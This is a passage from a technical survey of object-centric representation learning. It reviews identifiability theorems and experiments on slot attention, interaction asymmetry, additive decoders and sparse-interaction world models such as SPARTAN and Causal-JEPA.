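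Like the manipulability test, the proof depends on which pushes are available. If someone could move the blocks only with the slider and the screw, which change the sum and the difference one at a time, the same argument would recover those two quantities. The argument also applies equally well to viewing direction and to objects. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, turning one's head shifts everything in view but changes very few latent variables.

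Pushing a ball across a table usually changes both of its coordinates at once. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the learner can then separate the balls from one another, although it may mix up the two coordinates of each ball. This comes close to finding objects, because it groups the variables that change together under a push. But the learner has to know which pushes act on the same ball, even if it doesn't know which ball that is. A robot might know this because it kept hold of one ball through several pushes, but then it would already have a way to tell when it was dealing with the same object.

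If the groups of variables that change together overlap, the learner can separate them further. Let h₁ and v₁ be the horizontal and vertical coordinates of one ball and h₂ the horizontal coordinate of another. Pushing the balls one at a time shows that some output of the encoder has the form

a₁h₁ + a₂v₁ + a₃

Pushing both balls sideways together, and then both of them up or down, shows that the same output also has the form

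b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + b₃

The two expressions have to agree for all positions, so a₂ and b₂ are zero and the output depends only on h₁. The learner has now separated the coordinates of a single ball, so it has divided the scene more finely than into objects. A wider range of pushes therefore doesn't always bring the result closer to a list of objects.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their method on drawings of two, three and four coloured balls. They matched each estimated variable with a true one and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. When each push moved one ball along one axis, the scores were 0.994, 0.981 and 0.975 respectively. When each push changed two coordinates, the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 with as many different pushes as coordinates, and from 0.86 to 0.93 with one push for every pair of coordinates.

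The theorems assume that the learner sees the result of every push on every scene, or at least on very similar scenes. In tests with 20 evenly distributed latent variables and no images, the score for separating groups of two fell from 0.85 to 0.51 when each example received only one random push. The pushes must also be the only difference between the images. If a ball rolls off the table after a push, the method uses the image from just after the push and ignores the fall.

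### Two identical blocks

All these proofs assume that different values of the latent variables always produce different images. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, point out that this assumption fails when a scene contains interchangeable objects. If two identical red blocks sit on the track at 20 and 50 centimetres, we can describe the scene as (20, 50) or, listing the blocks in the opposite order, as (50, 20). Both descriptions produce the same image, so the map from latent variables to images isn't one-to-one, and no encoder can tell which one produced the image. A scene with four identical objects has 24 such descriptions.

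This ambiguity is a problem because it affects comparisons between images, not only the labels. Suppose someone moves one block from 20 to 25 while another stays at 50. An encoder might describe the earlier image as (20, 50) and the later one as (50, 25). Both descriptions are correct, but the first number has changed by 30 and the second by −25, so the move no longer looks like a change to one variable.

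Always listing the blocks from left to right works only until one passes the other. If someone lifts the block at 30 over the block at 50 and puts it down at 60, the list changes from (30, 50) to (50, 60), so again both numbers change.

Mansouri and colleagues use four identical balls at the corners of a square to show that the problem is more general. If we gradually rotate the square by 90 degrees, the last image is the same as the first, so the encoder has to give the same list for both. But each ball has moved to the next corner, so the list would be different if its numbers had followed every ball smoothly. The encoder therefore has to switch abruptly, at some point in the rotation, which numbers describe which ball. Ordinary neural networks have difficulty learning such jumps.

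The effect is large in practice. Mansouri and colleagues applied Ahuja and colleagues' method to images of flat shapes, using an ordinary image network to estimate the shapes' positions. When each shape had its own colour, the scores were 0.96, 0.99 and 0.98 for two, three and four shapes. When the shapes were interchangeable, the scores fell to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.21.

### Matching slots across a pair

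Mansouri and colleagues solve this by describing an image as an unordered set. They use slot attention, a type of neural network that represents an image as several slots, each a group of numbers meant to describe one object. The slots compete for regions of the image, and a decoder draws a separate picture from each slot and merges the pictures to reconstruct the whole image. In their version, each region goes mostly to one slot, and random noise breaks ties between slots, which allows the sudden switches that the rotating balls require.

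Each slot contains 64 numbers, and a small network p, which is the same for every slot, turns them into one number for each property. The theory behind this arrangement needs several assumptions:

- All the objects have the same kinds of property, such as position, colour and size.
- Each object has its own set of pixels, and those pixels alone are enough to determine its properties.
- The network divides the image into exactly these sets of pixels.
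- Each pair of images differs in one property of one object, and the pairs between them cover every property.

Strictly speaking, the assumption about pixels fails when one cup partly hides another, because the visible part of the back cup also depends on where the front cup is.

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the slots for the image before the change, s̃₁, s̃₂ and so on those for the image after it, and x̂ the reconstruction of image x. The network learns by reducing the average of

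‖x − x̂‖² + minᵢⱼ ‖p(s̃ⱼ) − p(sᵢ) − δ‖²

The x̂ term makes the slots keep enough information to reconstruct the image. The rest of the formula compares every slot before the change with every slot after it and keeps only the pair that best fits a change of δ.

Suppose that position is the identical blocks' only property and δ is 5. The blocks are at 20 and 50 before the push and at 25 and 50 after it. The four possible matches have the following squared errors.

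| Position before | Matched with 25 | Matched with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 625 |
| 50 | 900 | 25 |

Matching 20 with 25 gives the smallest error, so the method identifies the block that moved regardless of slot order. In practice, the slots for the later image start from their values for the earlier one. This usually preserves their order, so the method only has to compare each slot with its own later version. In most tests, Mansouri and colleagues gave the method a fixed value of 0.1 instead of the true sizes of the changes.

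The slots also reduce the kinds of change that a learner needs to see, from k × d to d for k objects with d properties. With four objects and five properties, an encoder that produces a single list has 20 separate variables to learn, so it needs 20 kinds of change. But if the same network p reads every slot, a change in one block's colour also teaches it how to read the colours of the others, so five kinds of change are enough.

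To prove this, Mansouri and colleagues first give each object a visible label, such as its own colour, so that the earlier theorem applies. For k objects with d latent variables each, the theorem requires k × d changes. Mansouri and colleagues then assume the image has been correctly divided into objects. Each object becomes a separate problem, so the same theorem requires only d changes.

In an experiment with four shapes, the advantage was much greater than fourfold. The slot method recovered position, colour and shape almost perfectly from 100 training examples, while an ordinary network needed about a hundred times as many, even when the shapes had distinguishing marks. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing p, because the two networks differ in other ways and the slot network had already learned to reconstruct images.

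### What do the pairs add to the slots?

Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on flat shapes and on simulated solids resting on a floor. The table gives the average correlation between the estimated and true properties in scenes with two, three and four objects. "Five properties" means the two position coordinates, colour, size and rotation.

| Method | Flat shapes, position only | Flat shapes, five properties | Solids, five properties |
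|---|---|---|---|
| Slots trained with pairs | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Slots trained only to reconstruct images | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.77, 0.78 |
| Ordinary network, marked objects | 0.96, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 | Not tested |
| Ordinary network, interchangeable objects | 0.40, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.42, 0.27 | Not tested |

The slots trained only to reconstruct images were given no information about which things changed separately. Mansouri and colleagues scored these slots using their principal components, the directions in which the slots' numbers vary most. This worked perfectly for the positions of flat shapes, without any pairs. They suggest this is because the network receives the location of each image region as an input. Pairs helped most with the solids, where they raised the scores for position and colour alone from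 about 0.7 to 0.99.

The researchers also used the true property values to fit a linear formula that predicts them from the reconstruction-only slots. It scored 1.0 in every setting, so the slots already contained all the information about each object's properties before the network saw any pairs. The network learned from the pairs which combinations of a slot's numbers correspond to separate properties, such as colour and size.

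The method therefore provides little evidence about whether separate change can reveal where one object ends and the next begins. Its theorem is about recovering the properties of objects once the image has been divided correctly. Mansouri and colleagues take the division from the slot architecture and justify it with other proofs about the form of the image generator. They also give the network one slot for each object and one for the background, so the number of objects is set in advance. Learning from pairs adjusts the slots as well as p, which could in principle improve the division, but the results don't measure whether it does.

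If two blocks of different colours are glued together, slots trained for reconstruction might well represent them separately. A push would then change both slots, which violates the assumption that each pair differs in one property of one object. In Ahuja and colleagues' theorem about groups of variables, the pushes determine what belongs together, so there would be no reason to separate the glued blocks. But that theorem fails for interchangeable objects, so neither approach gives a full account of how to find objects by their separate changes.

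The scenes are also simple. They contain at most four objects, the flat shapes never overlap, and the backgrounds are plain. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would be more complex. They chose each object's properties independently of the other objects' properties, which they think partly explains why slots trained without pairs did so well.

### Actions in kitchens and simulated homes

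*Causal Triplet* tests similar ideas in more realistic scenes. The task is to identify an action, such as opening, breaking or turning on, from images taken before and after it. The benchmark has 100,000 pairs of images from simulated homes, with seven actions and 24 types of object, and 2,632 pairs from videos of people in real kitchens. In the videos, the camera moves and hands cover things, which changes much more of the image than just the object someone acted on. This breaks the assumption, common to the methods above, that everything else stays the same.

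For the simulated rooms, the researchers compared an ordinary image network with one that received a perfect outline, or oracle mask, of the object that had changed. They measured accuracy on object types that had appeared in training and on types that hadn't.

| Model | Familiar types of object | New types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| The same network with oracle masks | 0.90 | 0.42 |
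| Learned slots, averaged | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Learned slots, every combination across the pair | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Learned slots, matched across the pair | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The masks improved accuracy on new types of object by 40%, but they also marked which object someone had acted on, in addition to dividing the scene into objects. A model given the outline of every object in the room, but not which one had changed, would probably gain less.

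The learned slots did worse than the ordinary network, which didn't represent objects separately. Their reconstructions were blurry, and they often divided the scenes badly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers kept the slot network fixed during training to name actions but let the ordinary network adapt. Even so, matching slots across the pair worked better than averaging them, so the slots helped somewhat in finding what had changed.

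In the real kitchens, a network that had learned to group image regions by training on a large collection of internet data did slightly better. On new types of object, matching its groups across each pair gave an accuracy of 0.27, compared with 0.24 for averaging the groups and 0.17 for an ordinary network.

Even images with only one object were difficult when actions and objects were correlated. If the only things people open in the training images are cupboards and the only things they turn on are lamps, a model can infer the action from the object without recognising what happened to it. An ordinary network named the action correctly 96% of the time for combinations like those it had trained on, but only 36% of the time for new combinations of the same actions and objects. The researchers could also identify the type of object from the network's internal description of the action with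 87% accuracy.

They tried two remedies. Training the network to remove information about the object from its description of the action raised accuracy on new combinations to 41%. Training it so that each action changes only a few parts of the image's description raised accuracy to 47%, but this required labels showing which parts each action affects, and the methods based on unlabelled pairs were meant to avoid such labels. Each method's results also had a spread of 13 to 18 percentage points between training runs, so these gains are less certain than they appear from the averages.

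These scores date from 2023, and methods for finding objects in ordinary images have improved since then. SpelkeNet's outlines, for example, could replace the slots in a test like this one. But a model using them would still have to work out which object had changed, whereas the oracle masks provided that information.

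## Can objects be recovered because their parts interact more than separate objects do?

Mansouri and colleagues relied on other proofs, which need only single images, to justify dividing an image into objects. These proofs restrict how the renderer can combine variables from different slots, which rules out mixtures such as the sum and difference of two blocks' positions.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, give the most general version of this restriction: "Parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts." Their concepts include events and attributes, but their first example is a car. A car can move without affecting the structure of the street, buildings or people around it, but its front half can't move without its back half if it is to remain a car. They accept that separate things also interact, as when a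 shiny cube reflects a cylinder, but they think these interactions are simpler because they generally leave the structure of both things intact.

The car argument is close to independent manipulability. The mathematical version is about something else, namely how latent variables combine to produce each pixel.

### Orders of interaction

Suppose a camera sees a red block and a blue block as two blurred patches of light on a strip of pixels. The red block has brightness a and position p, and the blue block has brightness b and position q. The pixel at place l then has the value

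x(l) = a·φ(l − p) + b·φ(l − q)

where φ(u) = e^(−u²/2) is a smooth bump. Brady and colleagues rank the interaction between two groups of latent variables as follows:

- At order 0 there is no interaction, because no pixel responds to both groups.
- At order 1 or below, both groups may affect the same pixel, but its response to one doesn't depend on the value of the other. In symbols, ∂²x/∂u∂v = 0 for every u in the first group and v in the second.
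- At order n or below, every derivative of order n + 1 that includes at least one variable from each group is zero.

For the two blocks, the second derivatives are as follows.

| Variables | Second derivative of the pixel at l | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red brightness and red position | (l − p)·φ(l − p) | Moving a bright block changes a pixel more than moving a dim one |
| Red brightness and blue brightness | 0 | The two patches of light simply add up |
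| Red position and blue position | 0 | The same |
| Red brightness and blue position | 0 | The same |

Interaction asymmetry requires two conditions to hold for some number n. Variables in different slots must interact only at order n or below, and no slot can be split into two parts that interact only at order n or below. The blocks meet both conditions with n = 1 if each has its own slot and both are visible. The second condition must hold in every scene, even if we replace a slot's variables with combinations of them, because otherwise a change of coordinates could split the slot. Painting the two halves of a block in different brightnesses doesn't split its slot, because the block's position still interacts with both brightnesses.

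We can now reject the sum and difference. If both brightnesses are 1, and s = p + q and d = p − q, then

∂²x/∂s∂d = ¼[φ″(l − p) − φ″(l − q)]

With the blocks at 0 and 3, this is about −0.27 for the pixel at 0. So a renderer that stored the sum in one slot and the difference in another would need interaction above order 1 between those slots.

The choice of n affects how finely the scene divides. The two blurred patches overlap, so the blocks must share a slot at n = 0, but each can have its own at n = 1.

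### What the theorems guarantee

Brady and colleagues assume that the true renderer satisfies interaction asymmetry. Their main theorem is that if a learner finds a smooth, reversible renderer that reproduces the images and keeps the interaction between its slots to order n or below, each of its slots must describe exactly one true slot. The order of the slots and the coordinates inside each one may differ from the true ones. They prove the theorem for n = 0, 1 and 2, and conjecture that it also holds for larger n.

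The proof is by contradiction. If the learner put the red block's brightness in one slot and its position in another, it would have to produce an interaction of order 2 between those slots, but interactions between slots are limited to order 1. A further condition on the derivatives prevents the learner from removing the interaction by relabelling the variables. The images must also have enough pixels. For four objects with five variables each, the case n = 2 needs at least 370 numbers per image, and a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288.

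Unlike Locatello and colleagues' theorem about pairs, this theorem allows the latent variables to be statistically dependent, so it can cover objects that tend to appear together, such as forks and knives. But each variable must be able to vary at least slightly while the others stay fixed, and the training scenes must form a connected range.

A second theorem, also for n up to 2, covers combinations of objects that never appeared in training. It relies on the fact that a renderer with limited interaction must have the form

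x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + mixed terms

where zₖ is the list of variables in slot k and the mixed terms are polynomials of degree n at most. For n = 0 and n = 1 there are no mixed terms. Suppose the training images never show two balls both high up. Each pixel of the missing image then follows from three images that the learner has seen:

x(high, high) = x(high, low) + x(low, high) − x(low, low)

For n = 2, the right-hand side may also include a term such as c·p·q, where p and q are the two changes in height. The learner can work out c from scenes it has already seen.

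### Two earlier results as special cases

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* covers the case n = 0, in which each pixel depends on at most one slot, though which slot it is can change from scene to scene. The paper expresses the idea that a slot can't be split using the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent ways a set of pixels can change when the slot's variables change slightly. If a patterned, rigid block can slide in two directions, each half can change in two independent ways, but so can the whole block, which means the halves share information. If one slot held two loose blocks, each free to slide in two directions, the whole could change in four ways, the sum of its parts, so the slot would contain two objects. We used the same reasoning to treat a rigid block as one object when we counted the numbers needed to describe its motion. Brady and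 colleagues prove that the earlier paper's two assumptions are equivalent to interaction asymmetry with n = 0.

The case n = 1 comes from Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their renderer draws one picture from each slot and adds the pictures together. The pictures must also respond to the latent variables in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Lachapelle and colleagues give a small example with two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and four pixels:

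xₖ = z₁ᵏ + (z₂ + 1)ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here z₁ lies between −1 and 0, and z₂ between 0 and 1. The first two pixels don't rule out the sum and difference of z₁ and z₂ as alternative variables, because each pixel's second derivative with respect to the sum and difference is zero. The third pixel does rule them out, because its derivative is 1.5·(z₁ − z₂ − 1), which is never zero in this range. If all the pixels responded linearly, the sum and difference would be as valid a choice as the original variables.

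The researchers tested this on images of two coloured balls by comparing an additive decoder (the learned version of the renderer) with one that could combine the latent variables freely. A score of 100 means the learned slots match the true ones perfectly.

| Test | Additive decoder | Unrestricted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move up and down | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| The same, on unseen images with both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
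| Balls move in two directions, independently | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Balls move in two directions, with dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reproduced the training images accurately, so the restriction accounts for the difference in how well they separated the balls. But when the balls could move in two directions, the researchers left out every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder can't produce such images. The theory also doesn't cover identical objects, and neither did Ahuja and colleagues' theorems.

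The guarantee about unseen combinations covers some that could never occur, such as two solid blocks in the same place. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption to ensure that the new images are reasonable. Here, the fact that solids can't overlap only limits which scenes are possible.

### Occlusion exceeds every order

Brady and colleagues extended the theory to n = 2 partly to cover scenes where objects hide each other. The mixed terms allow some interaction between objects. For example, if a mirror with reflectivity r adds r·b to a pixel, where b is the blue block's brightness, then r and b interact at order 2.

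Ordinary occlusion is harder. Suppose the red block is in front of the blue one and covers a share m(p) of some pixel. The pixel's value is then

x = m(p)·a + [1 − m(p)]·b

The interaction between p and b can be limited to order n only if m(p) is a polynomial. But m is exactly 0 while the red block is elsewhere and exactly 1 while it covers the pixel. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so no finite n is high enough. The theorems can therefore apply only approximately to scenes with occlusion. The same is true of scenes where a mirror's reflectivity varies and its reflection also moves.

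Sharp edges are a further problem because the theorems require smooth renderers, and the brightness at a point can jump when an edge crosses it. *Beyond ICA* (2026) replaces continuity and differentiability with an algebraic condition on the symmetries of the problem, and makes use of discontinuities. It also drops the assumption that different latent variables produce different images. These changes could help with occlusion and identical blocks, but someone would first have to show that scenes made of objects satisfy the algebraic condition.

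### A penalty on attention

To apply the principle to larger images, Brady and colleagues use a Transformer decoder, which draws each pixel from a weighted mixture of the slots. The weights for each pixel add up to 1. The researchers penalise sharing by multiplying every pair of weights and adding up the products:

penalty = Σₗ Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ>ⱼ₎ Aₗⱼ·Aₗₖ

where Aₗₖ is the weight of slot k in pixel l. A pixel that uses only one slot adds nothing to the penalty. One that uses two slots equally adds 0.25. A second penalty discourages the model from using more latent variables than it needs.

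The first penalty discourages slots from sharing any pixel, and Brady and colleagues only conjecture that it also limits higher-order interactions. So in practice it pushes the model towards n = 0, although their theory also covers larger values of n.

They tested the method on two collections of images. Sprites shows two to four flat shapes on a black background, and the shapes rarely overlap. CLEVR6 shows two to six simulated solids, which cast shadows and reflect each other. In the table, "grouping" assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most and measures how well the resulting groups match the true objects. "Separation" measures how close each pixel comes to depending on a single slot. Scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

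| Model | Sprites: grouping, separation | CLEVR6: grouping, separation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5, 57.0 | 92.7, 54.8 |
| Transformer, interaction penalty only | 82.8, 73.8 | 79.2, 51.6 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 92.6, 92.8 | 96.6, 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6, 95.0 | 96.5, 83.8 |
| Slot attention, each slot drawn separately | 89.2, 91.4 | 97.0, 95.3 |

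The full method did much better than the plain Transformer, but most of the gain came from the capacity penalty. Adding the interaction penalty to the capacity penalty changed the grouping scores by no more than a point. By itself, the interaction penalty made grouping worse on CLEVR6, though results varied widely between runs. Brady and colleagues found that penalising capacity can also reduce interaction between slots, even without an explicit interaction penalty, which may explain why the capacity penalty worked so well.

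The decoder in the last row draws each slot separately, so it keeps the slots apart almost perfectly on CLEVR6. However, it fails to draw the reflections, which the regularised Transformer does draw. A high separation score is therefore desirable only if the objects in the scene don't affect each other's pixels.

### Unseen combinations and later criticism

Those experiments didn't test unseen combinations. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, did, using realistic computer-generated images with one or two of 32 kinds of animal on one of 10 backgrounds. They first tested encoders without letting them use a decoder on the new images. Encoders trained from scratch were at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. On new combinations they did as follows:

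- For new pairs of animals, accuracy was between 96% and 99.9%.
- For animals with new textures, it was between 53% and 65%.
- For animals on new backgrounds, it was below 0.01% when the encoders learned from labels and 7.9% when they learned without them.

The animals in the pairs never hid one another, so those scenes fit the case n = 0, whereas an animal always hides part of its background. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that combinations are harder when their parts share pixels, although backgrounds differ from animals in other ways.

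Brady and colleagues explain the failures by showing that limits on interaction are simple to state for a decoder but not for an encoder. A decoder's derivatives must follow the same rule everywhere, while the matching rule for an encoder depends on the shape of the whole set of possible images, including those it hasn't seen. The researchers therefore used the decoder to interpret new images. They searched for slots from which it could redraw the new image, and they trained the encoder on pictures the decoder had composed from familiar slots. Both methods improved accuracy on new backgrounds without extra data. Starting with encoders trained on very large image collections also improved accuracy, and decoders with fewer restrictions on interaction handled some new combinations too. Interaction asymmetry is therefore one way to get this ability, but the experiments don't suggest it is the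 only one.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues more broadly that there is a consistent lack of evidence that representing objects separately reduces the data a learner needs or helps it identify causal mechanisms. The experiments with animals partly answer the criticism about data, although they mainly compare ways of using slots rather than comparing slots with other representations. They don't address the criticism about causal mechanisms, because the objects in the images don't act on one another.

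### From images to motion

The interactions in these theorems are all in the renderer, and they can differ completely from the interactions that matter for sparse local interaction.

| Scene | Interaction in the image | Interaction in the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Two billiard balls collide in full view | None, because each pixel shows one ball | Strong, but only for a moment |
| Two magnets attract each other across a gap | None | Constant |
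| A cup passes in front of a vase | Strong, because the cup hides part of the vase | Negligible |
| A shiny cube reflects a cylinder | Some | Negligible |

The bond between the front and back of a car enters the theory only through the choice of latent variables. The car has a single position, which affects the pixels of both halves. If we gave each half its own position, the renderer would treat the halves like two cars parked bumper to bumper. But the distance between the two positions would never change, and the theorems require variables that can vary separately. A learner that uses as few latent variables as possible will therefore give the car one position. In this respect the theory is closer to independent manipulability than to sparse interaction, because it depends on which things vary separately across the images. Two toy cars that always move in step because they share a remote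 control would also get a single position.

The chain of four balls shows why the same definitions fail when applied to the rule that gives a scene's next state. Whether a spring is stiff or weak, its force is proportional to a difference in position, so all the second derivatives are zero. At n = 0, each ball interacts with its neighbour, which puts the whole chain in one slot. At n = 1 or above, even the stiff springs are too simple to hold a slot together. No value of n gives the two pairs, because they depend on the strength of the interactions and order measures only how complicated an interaction is.

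Real solids can even reverse the asymmetry. The atoms in a block barely move relative to one another, so the forces between them are nearly proportional to their displacements. The contact force between two blocks is zero until they touch and then rises steeply, so no finite order describes it, by the same argument as for occlusion. By this measure, separate blocks have more complex interactions than parts of the same block.

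A version for dynamics would therefore have to measure strength. Brady and colleagues mention one starting point, which is to define interaction through the logarithm of the latent variables' probability instead of through the renderer. They discuss this for a single moment, but we can extend it to two. Suppose the next state s′ is F(s) plus random noise, with the same variance σ² for every variable. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

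log P(s′ | s) = constant − Σⱼ [s′ⱼ − Fⱼ(s)]² / 2σ²

and differentiating with respect to one present variable and one next variable gives

∂² log P / ∂sᵢ∂s′ⱼ = (1/σ²)·∂Fⱼ/∂sᵢ

This is the Jacobian entry that Pitis and colleagues used to define the local causal graph, divided by the variance of the noise. It is large for a stiff spring, small for a weak one, and close to zero for an influence far below the noise. A theorem based on it would have to allow large entries between objects during collisions, whereas the current theorems require the limit on interaction between slots to hold in every scene.

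It would also have to deal with relabelling. Pixels stay the same however a learner describes the latent variables, so they provide a fixed reference. A rule for the next state has latent variables on both sides, so changing the description changes both sides. The sum and difference of two sliding blocks' positions could therefore obey equations of the same form as the positions themselves. Brady and colleagues note that conditions on the latent variables' distribution will not generally be enough without some restriction on the renderer. Combining the two kinds of constraint would use the images to fix what the variables mean and the motion to determine which belong together.

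The training videos would still have to show objects separating from one another. If a cup stands on the same spot of the same table in every video, one position is enough to draw both, and their motion doesn't distinguish them either.

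## Do learned world models gain from assuming sparse interaction?

A world model learns from motion, so sparse interaction can help it directly. Most of the time, the model could predict what each thing does from that thing alone. Pandaram and colleagues found that ordinary networks don't learn this sparsity on their own. Several groups have therefore built models that assume sparse interaction and compared them with models in which everything may affect everything.

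The interpretation of such a comparison depends on where the objects come from. A simulator can supply each object's position, a pretrained vision network can supply slots, or the model can learn its own division of the images. If the objects were supplied to the model, better predictions show that sparse coupling between them is a useful assumption, but not that this assumption could have been used to identify the objects in the first place.

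### Modules that seldom communicate

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of two balls that move almost independently and occasionally collide. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, could in principle learn such a scene. But keeping k independent processes separate would require a fraction (k − 1)/k of its internal connections to be exactly zero, or 80% for five processes.

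They instead divided the network into small recurrent modules, each with its own memory and update rules. At each step, every module weighs the current input against a blank one, and the few that give the real input the most weight become active. Only the active modules update their memories, and they can then read from the memories of all the others. The competition for inputs resembles the one between Parascandolo and colleagues' ten networks.

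Goyal and colleagues report that the modules specialised, and that this helped when some of the factors behind the data differed between training and testing. They weren't trying to beat highly tuned alternatives. They didn't give the modules any objects, but they didn't tie each module to an object either. Some modules specialised in patterns over time.

The design limits how many modules update and how much information they exchange, and only the limit on exchange corresponds to sparse interaction. A freely rolling ball interacts with almost nothing, but a module tracking it would have to be active at every step, because an inactive module's memory does not change.

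According to *SPARTAN*, several later models kept the sparse communication but applied their mechanisms to single objects or pairs of objects. SPARTAN itself uses one network for all the objects, with no separate modules, and makes the connections between objects sparse.

### SPARTAN and the price of an arrow

SPARTAN is a Transformer in which each object is a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. In ordinary attention, token i has a query qᵢ and token j has a key kⱼ, and the better they match, the more of j's information goes into the update of i. These attention weights are never exactly zero. Pitis and colleagues had obtained local causal graphs by ignoring the small weights, but a network can predict well with a small weight on the object that matters and larger weights on objects whose information does not affect its predictions. In that case, no cut-off gives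 the right graph.

SPARTAN switches each connection fully on or off. The probability that it is on is

P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The queries and keys depend on the present state of the scene, so the connections do too.

Stacking several layers creates indirect routes. If the first layer passes information from the red ball to the blue one, and the second from the blue ball to the green one, red influences green although neither layer connects them. SPARTAN therefore counts routes through the whole network. With two layers, the count is

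(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = A₂A₁ + A₂ + A₁ + I

where A₁ and A₂ are the on-off connections in each layer, and I records that every token keeps its own information. The route from red to green appears in A₂A₁. If the entry for a pair of objects is zero, the one can't have influenced the prediction for the other.

Training minimizes the average number of routes while keeping the prediction error as low as a fully connected model's. We therefore shouldn't expect the method to predict much better than a fully connected model.

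The researchers tested it on a version of Pong, on a two-dimensional physics game called CREATE with balls, cannons, ladders and walls, and on recordings of real traffic, where the task was to predict one vehicle's path. They compared it with a Transformer that had no penalty on connections and with a model that learned one fixed graph for all moments. The table gives the prediction error and then the number of arrows that differed between the learned graph and the reference graph. Lower is better for both.

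| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60, 1.51 | 246.6, 1.17 | 0.52, 6.84 |
| Transformer without the penalty | 8.83, 6.37 | 265.5, 6.29 | 0.51, 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36, 5.42 | 277.4, 8.77 | Not tested |

SPARTAN's errors were 3% and 7% lower than the plain Transformer's in the two games and 2% higher in traffic. Its graphs were much closer to the reference, even though the researchers chose the cut-off that made the Transformer's graphs look best. The traffic graphs are weaker evidence because their reference was people's judgement of which vehicles mattered, which *SPARTAN* calls subjective.

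A correct graph is more useful when the scene changes. The researchers removed objects that had no influence on the one being predicted, which shouldn't affect the prediction. In traffic, this changed the plain Transformer's error by 33% on average. SPARTAN's error changed by less than 22%, which was the best result of an earlier method that trained on altered data. The fixed graph was fairly robust in Pong, where its error changed by 22%, because the arrows there stay mostly the same. In CREATE, where arrows appear and disappear, its error changed by 74%.

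They also altered the rules of the games, for example by changing the strength of gravity. Each altered version had its own extra token, and the penalty also counted the arrows from this token to the objects. This favoured explaining each alteration as a change in the behaviour of as few objects as possible, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. After five sequences from an altered game, SPARTAN had the lowest errors of the models tested. On alterations included in its training, it often did as well as if it had been told which one applied. The researchers expect less success with entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

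These interactions are sparse but often not local. The paddles in Pong follow the ball from across the court. In traffic, a vehicle far ahead can affect a car when a nearby one in the opposite lane does not. Limiting each vehicle's attention to its nearest neighbours made a Transformer more robust, but still less robust than SPARTAN.

The objects were given in every test. For the games, the researchers supplied a true outline of each object and encoded each object separately. The traffic data consisted of recorded tracks and map lines.

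### Recovering masses from collisions

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* uses the same kind of network to recover hidden constants, such as masses and spring stiffness, from objects' motion. One part of the model summarises a recorded motion in a few numbers. Another part must reproduce the motion from these numbers and the starting state, using as few connections as possible from the numbers to the objects.

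Here sparsity can rule out storing two constants as a sum and a difference. Suppose θ₁ is the friction of the red block and θ₂ that of the blue one. Each affects one block, so the graph has two arrows. If a model stored (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/2 instead, each number would affect both blocks, and the graph would have four arrows. The same reasoning failed for the positions of two sliding blocks, but here the positions are given and only the constants can be redefined.

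The paper proves that, under some further conditions, a model can recover a constant if no other constant affects everything that it affects. The masses of colliding balls fail this criterion under one fixed graph, because every mass may affect every ball. With local graphs, a constant can't be recovered only if another constant affects all the same things at all times. When ball 1 hits ball 2, both masses affect both balls, so that collision doesn't distinguish the two masses. If ball 1 later hits ball 3, only ball 1's mass affects both collisions.

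In tests on four simulated systems, the fixed-graph and SPARTAN-based models both recovered the constants almost perfectly when a fixed graph was enough. With five bouncing balls, the fixed-graph model recovered none of them, while the SPARTAN-based model succeeded consistently. A Transformer without any penalty also did well on the bouncing balls, though not on every system, so attention alone sometimes favours sparse graphs. All the models reproduced the motion about equally well, but the learned constants were easier to interpret, and changing one afterwards altered the simulated motion in a physically sensible way. The simulator supplied the state of each object, and the researchers had to specify the number of constants in advance.

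### Hiding whole objects

SPARTAN penalizes the use of other objects in predicting an object. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite and makes using them necessary. Earlier work had found that a model with a separate slot for each object can still predict each one mostly from its own past and neglect how the others affect it, so *Causal-JEPA* hides that past from the model.

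A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a vision network's representation of the next frames rather than their pixels. In Causal-JEPA, that representation is a set of slots from a pretrained network that stays fixed. During training, some slots are hidden throughout the recent past, except in the earliest frame, which is kept to show which object is missing. The model has to fill in the hidden history and predict the future of every object. After training, it receives the full history.

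Hiding an object during training helps a model learn about interaction mainly when that object interacts with others. If a hidden ball strikes a visible one, the model can infer something about the hidden ball's path from the visible ball's recoil. A hidden ball that touches nothing provides no such evidence.

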